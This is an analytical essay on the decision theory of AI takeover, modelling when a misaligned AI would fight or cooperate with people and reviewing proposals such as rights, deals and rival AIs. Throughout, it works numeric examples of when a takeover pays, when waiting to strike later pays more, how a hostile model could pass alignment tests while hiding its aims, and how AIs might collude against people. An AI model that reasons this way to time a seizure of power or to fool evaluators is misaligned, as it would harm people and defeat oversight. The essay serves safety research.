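An AI with its own goals and some chance of seizing control would have to choose between cooperating with people and fighting them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both are useful for most purposes. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) replied that this is less alarming when the AI is unsure of winning, because a lower chance of success also gives it less reason to fight.

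### When a takeover is worth attempting

Let p be the chance that a takeover succeeds. Let W be what the AI gets if it succeeds, F what it gets if it fails, and C what it gets by cooperating, each counted over the whole future. The AI attempts a takeover if

pW + (1 − p)F > C, which means p > (C − F)/(W − F).

With W = 100, F = 0 and C = 60, the AI needs more than a 60% chance of success. If people treat it well enough to raise C to 90, it has more to lose and needs more than a 90% chance, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

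A lenient response to failure has the opposite effect. If people would retrain a defeated AI and put it back to work, F might be 40, and with C = 60 the AI would gamble whenever its chance of success was better than one in three. People's plans for an AI that behaves well also matter. If they intend to replace it next month, C might be only 5, and with F = 0 the AI would gamble at any chance better than one in twenty.

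Shulman suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. An AI that has no use for more than 1% of the world's resources reaches C = 90 with a share of 0.9%, while one that values every extra unit equally needs 90%. Attitudes to risk also matter. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* cites Shulman on the danger of AIs that like taking risks. Suppose people offer an AI 60% of everything, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, it does better by fighting only when its chance of success is above 60%. That threshold rises to 77% if it values resources by the square root of its share, and falls to 36% if it values them by the square.

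Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows that a farsighted AI can have reason to take over where a less patient one would cooperate, because it gives more weight to the risk of being shut down in later rounds. Suppose an AI earns 1 a round while it is running, and in each round people have a 1% chance of shutting it down for good. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. A takeover earns nothing in the round when it happens and 1 in every later round, which is worth 99, so the AI takes over unless doing so brings other losses of more than about 49. With δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth about 9.2 and a takeover at most 9, so the AI cooperates.

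Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds. If it could fail and leave the AI with nothing, the farsighted AI would need about a 51% chance of success, even if it gave up nothing to make the attempt.

These calculations describe an AI that correctly works out what benefits it. Most of the kings in Borah's experiment failed to do this. An AI might also misjudge this and attack when it would do better to cooperate.

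### Waiting, and acting first

Saklakov's AI takes over immediately or never, because its situation is the same in every round. An AI that expects to grow stronger can also cooperate now and attack later. Suppose again that W = 100, C = 60, F = 0 and δ = 0.9, and that the AI's chance of success is 70% now and 95% in the next round. Attacking now is worth 70, already more than cooperating forever. But one more round of cooperation is worth 6, and attacking afterwards is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 today, so waiting is worth 91.5.

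A hostile AI has less reason to wait if people might retrain or replace it in the meantime. If the chance of that is above about 25%, and the AI would then get nothing, it does better by attacking now. Replacing models frequently therefore gives a hostile AI more reason to attack while it is weak. That may be safer for people, because a weak AI is more likely to fail, and its failure would warn them.

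People also have to decide whether to act against AI systems while they still can. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) compares people to Powell's declining state, which attacks before it becomes too weak to do so. One of Goldstein's historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could build a bomb. With AI, acting first could mean shutting systems down or taking away their resources.

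Goldstein expects power to shift unusually fast. More data and computing power have improved AI fairly predictably, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems can help build better ones. This last factor is already a practical concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI, agreed with Anthropic, which makes Claude, that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

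The AI may have its own reasons to fear an attack. *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) argues that researchers have worried about AIs pursuing assigned goals in unexpected ways but neglected the chance that an AI would see people as a threat and try to eliminate them. Saklakov proves that if the AI would lose nothing by taking over, and both sides know this, there is no stable peaceful equilibrium. In that case, either people try to shut the AI down because they expect an attack, or the AI attacks before they can.

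A compromise may be hard to design because the two sides would be bargaining over power. Goldstein cites an AI's right to improve itself and people's right to switch it off. An AI allowed even limited self-improvement would be stronger in the next negotiation, and one that accepted an off-switch would be weaker. This is the problem of Fearon's mountain pass, so small concessions may be safer than large ones.

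The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything, the AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, and people think it has a 5% chance. The AI will accept no less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and people will accept no less than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. These add up to 1.24 times what exists, so no split would satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because nobody has fought such a war, tests of AI abilities are a poor guide to who would win, and many people may assume that an AI could never win.

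A conflict between humans and AIs could be hard to limit once it began. Armies have often spared each other's civilians partly because both sides had civilians to lose, and have stopped at coastlines and borders because both sides recognised them. An AI may have no cities, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Tit for tat needs a response that resembles the original offence, and humans and AIs may have no such response available. Goldstein considers giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

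All of this concerns AIs roughly as powerful as people. Goldstein accepts that bargaining models stop being useful when one side is vastly stronger, as with humans who step on anthills. An AI that could win while losing almost nothing would have little reason to bargain, and people would have lost the chance to act first.

### The case for continued trade

Some economists and writers on AI expect advanced AIs to keep dealing peacefully with people even after surpassing them. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should worry less about whether AIs share their values and more about whether AIs and people live under the same law. We already live safely among strangers who want very different things, because the law protects property and contracts. Hanson points out, for example, that younger workers do not usually kill retired people for their savings. AIs would also need law to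 keep the peace among themselves, and seizing one group's property could make every other owner feel less secure.

But retired people have other protections. They vote, they have children who love them, and the young expect to be old one day, much like the people in Vanderschraaf's model. AIs don't expect to become human, and if they could reliably distinguish people from other owners, they could rob people without making each other feel threatened.

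Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, argues that AIs with different goals would usually do better by compromising with people than by fighting them. According to a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, this makes sense if the losses from war usually exceed the gains, as many social scientists think. But a single, unified agent with enough power and no concern for others would, according to the same comment, plausibly try to take control. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for a world with many AIs, none powerful enough to ignore the rest.

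*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* suggests that AI and people could settle into mutualism, as species do when each provides something the other needs, and notes that such species often pose no threat to each other. Mohseni's doubts about exchange mutualism apply here, since an AI may come to provide for itself whatever people once supplied.

Optimists often also cite comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to make. Yudkowsky replies that the principle shows that trade can be better than no dealings at all, but not that trading with people is better for the AI than taking what they have. Comparative advantage did not prevent horses from being slaughtered once cars replaced them.

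Suppose an AI gains 1 a round by trading with people who run a power station, but could gain 20 a round by seizing the station and using the electricity itself. Trading is better for the AI than ignoring people, as Ricardo's principle implies, but seizing the station could be better still. If seizing it costs 100 in one round, it is the better choice for the AI when its δ is above about 0.84.

Yudkowsky makes a good case that abundance alone would not protect people from an AI with most of the solar system's resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but giving up even that little is a loss to an AI that gets nothing in return. He points out that billionaires do not hand out even tiny fractions of their wealth to everyone who asks. As we saw earlier, however, even a little concern for the weak is enough when sparing them takes almost nothing. So whether AIs would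 leave people alone may depend on whether they have any such concern at all.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that the prospect of much greater resources could reduce the incentive to fight, even though the two sides would still compete over how to divide any fixed amount. Suppose an AI and people have one unit each and could have 1,000 each by cooperating, while the AI could have all 2,000 by winning a fight. If each tenfold increase is equally valuable to the AI, cooperation is worth 3 and victory about 3.3. Even if losing would only leave the AI with its original unit, worth 0, fighting is the better choice only if its chance of winning is above about 91%. The argument is much weaker for an AI that values every additional unit equally, because it needs only about a 50% chance.

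### Peace among AIs

Advanced AIs might also fight each other. In an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Clifton asks why they would fight if another outcome would leave all of them better off. The main causes are familiar from wars between states. Each side may hide its strength or willingness to fight, or may be unable to make a credible promise to keep a settlement.

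AIs may be better than states at solving both problems. An AI could let a rival inspect a copy of it, or two AIs could jointly build a successor designed to carry out their agreement. But AIs may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can do these things, and an AI that slows down to make itself easier to inspect could fall behind its rivals. Some AIs might also be too complicated for anyone to inspect thoroughly.

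Binding promises can cause fights. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100, and each must commit to a demand before knowing what the other will do. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will accept whatever is left. Committing to demand 70 then brings 56 on average, more than the 50 from an equal split. If both make this commitment, they cannot reach an agreement, although each made a reasonable choice given what it believed. Clifton suggests that AIs could commit in advance to a second bargaining process for resolving such clashes. More credible commitments could also make threats more tempting.

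Some AIs may be more inclined to fight because of how developers trained them. If training rewards an agent for scoring higher than its opponents, the agent can succeed by lowering their scores as well as by raising its own. Clifton warns that this could encourage spite, where an agent values harming others as an end in itself.

Peace among AIs would spare people a war that could be disastrous for them, but it would not necessarily give them a share of the benefits. Suppose two AIs control 40 units each and people control 20. If the AIs cannot trust each other, each may leave people alone because it fears that attacking them would expose it to its rival. Once the AIs can make binding agreements, they could take people's 20 units and end up with 50 each. The pricing programs likewise kept prices high by not competing with each other. People would share in the benefits of cooperation among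 AIs only if some of the AIs cared about them, or if people still had something the AIs needed.

### Evidence from systems that could not win

An AI's good conduct is evidence about its aims only if a hostile AI would probably have behaved differently. A hostile AI that expected to lose a conflict might have behaved just as well.

Passing tests is much weaker evidence that a model is trustworthy when the model is better at hiding its aims. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be hostile or trustworthy, and it passes 20 tests. If a hostile model would give itself away in 10% of tests, it would have only a 12% chance of passing them all, so the chance that our model is hostile falls from 50% to 11%. A more capable hostile model might give itself away in only 1% of tests. It would then have an 82% chance of passing them all, and the chance that our model is hostile would fall only to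 45%.

Anthropic has had to make this kind of judgement about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then draws on experience with earlier models, an assessment of the current ones, and training processes designed to be adversarial. It lists several limitations, including that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, may recognise more of its tests than it thinks, and may change suddenly as they grow larger.

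METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, which they described as their best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

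This is mostly a judgement about p in Shulman's inequality. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 would have failed at a takeover, but weak evidence about whether their aims would have favoured one. A more capable model could have the same aims and a much higher p, so the judgement offers no reassurance about such a model. The review was fairly limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions.

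Developers could learn more from a test in which the AI wrongly believes that it could win, but fooling the AI becomes harder as it gets better at recognising tests. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is still no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AIs would try to seize control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, outsiders may be unable to tell whether training improved its aims or only taught it to pass. Studying what happens inside a model could help, because that evidence does not depend on how the model chooses to behave. However, Goldstein describes AI systems as famously hard to interpret.

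### Changing the AI's choice

Proposals for keeping an AI peaceful try to change different terms in Shulman's inequality. If a takeover is certain to succeed, p is 1, F drops out, and only the comparison between W and C matters.

| Proposal | Main effect | When p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights for AIs | Raises C | Prevents a takeover only if C is at least W |
| Deals with AIs | Raises C | Prevents a takeover only if C is at least W |
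| Several rival AIs | Lowers p | Has already failed |
| Slower growth in AI power | Delays the rise in p | Comes too late |
| Training AIs to care about people | Lowers W | Can still prevent a takeover |

**Legal rights.** *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein, proposes giving AIs rights to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI that can keep what it earns has more to lose from a war with humans, and many small trades let both sides build trust without risking everything at once. Goldstein also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight each other.

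But rights can also increase an AI's power. Suppose they raise C from 60 to 80, while the wealth that the AI accumulates raises its chance of success from 50% to 85%. The AI would have cooperated without rights, since 50 is less than 60, but with them it attacks, since 85 is more than 80. For rights to secure cooperation, the AI must also expect them to last. If C is 80 when people keep the law and 60 when they repeal it, and the chance of repeal is 50%, the expected value of C is only 70. Voting rights pose another problem, because an AI that can copy itself could soon outnumber human voters.

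**Deals.** People could instead make an AI a specific offer. Lukas Finnveden argues that it may be worth paying misaligned AIs to reveal their aims or work honestly. People might then learn that an AI is hostile before its successors become dangerous. A small payment could be enough if people made the deal early. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth nothing. If the AI has a 2% chance of success, trying has an expected value of 2, so an offer worth 3 is better. If the chance rises to 90%, the offer has to be worth at least 90.

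The AI also has to believe the offer. Finnveden therefore wants AI companies to be honest with their models, at least when they say that an offer is real. Convincing a model will be difficult when developers routinely test models with invented situations, since it may mistake a genuine offer for another test. People must also still be able to keep their promise when it comes due. An AI that expects its successors to control everything by then has no reason to accept the promise. People also cannot easily check whether the AI is doing its part, because a model that still hopes to take over could accept the offer and hide what it knows.

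**Rival AIs.** Several AIs of similar strength might restrain each other. *The polarity problem* argues that this would probably be safer for people than having one dominant AI. In its models, whether such a balance lasts depends on how long an attack takes to develop, how long a defence takes, and how far the defender is behind. Suppose the leading AI needs twelve months to prepare an attack. A rival that is six months behind and then needs four months to build a defence will be ready in ten months, before the attack. If faster research shortens the leader's preparation to eight months, the rival will be too late unless it speeds up as well.

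The AIs could also join forces against people. If a takeover needs five AIs, and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, all five will join about 33% of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, they will all join 80% of the time. Several copies of one model would therefore be a poor safeguard, as Za and colleagues' results also suggest. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, to make coordination harder. But those differences could also make them more likely to misjudge and fight each other.

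**Slower growth.** Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. This weakens people's reason to strike first, because in Powell's model war is less likely when the same shift in power happens in small steps. It also gives people time to improve their tests and find out whether other safeguards work. But the declining side can still lose everything in small steps. Unless people use the extra time to change what the AI wants or can do, the AI will reach the same probability of winning a conflict (p) later.

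Developers deciding whether to slow down face another prisoner's dilemma, because one that slows down alone may lose ground to competitors. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility also makes it harder for rivals to rely on Anthropic's restraint, so they may be less willing to slow down themselves.

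An AI that cares about people loses something by harming them, whatever its chance of success. Suppose a successful takeover would give the AI 100 and people would lose 100, while cooperation would give the AI 60 and people would lose nothing. If the AI gives people's losses 0.4 times the weight of its own gains, the value of a successful takeover (W) falls to 60, and it gains nothing by taking over even if it is certain to win. If rights or a deal raised the value of cooperation (C) to 90, a weight of 0.1 would be enough. Good treatment can therefore make up for weak concern, but not for a complete lack of it.

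Developers might fail to produce this concern, or produce a distorted form of it. An AI might care about people's comfort but not their freedom, and decide that they would be better off under its control. In its own view, a takeover would then not harm people, so W would not fall. The AI would have to care about letting people make their own decisions, including ones it thinks are mistaken. People would also have to judge whether training had succeeded while the AI was still too weak to win, which is when a hostile AI would have the most reason to appear caring.
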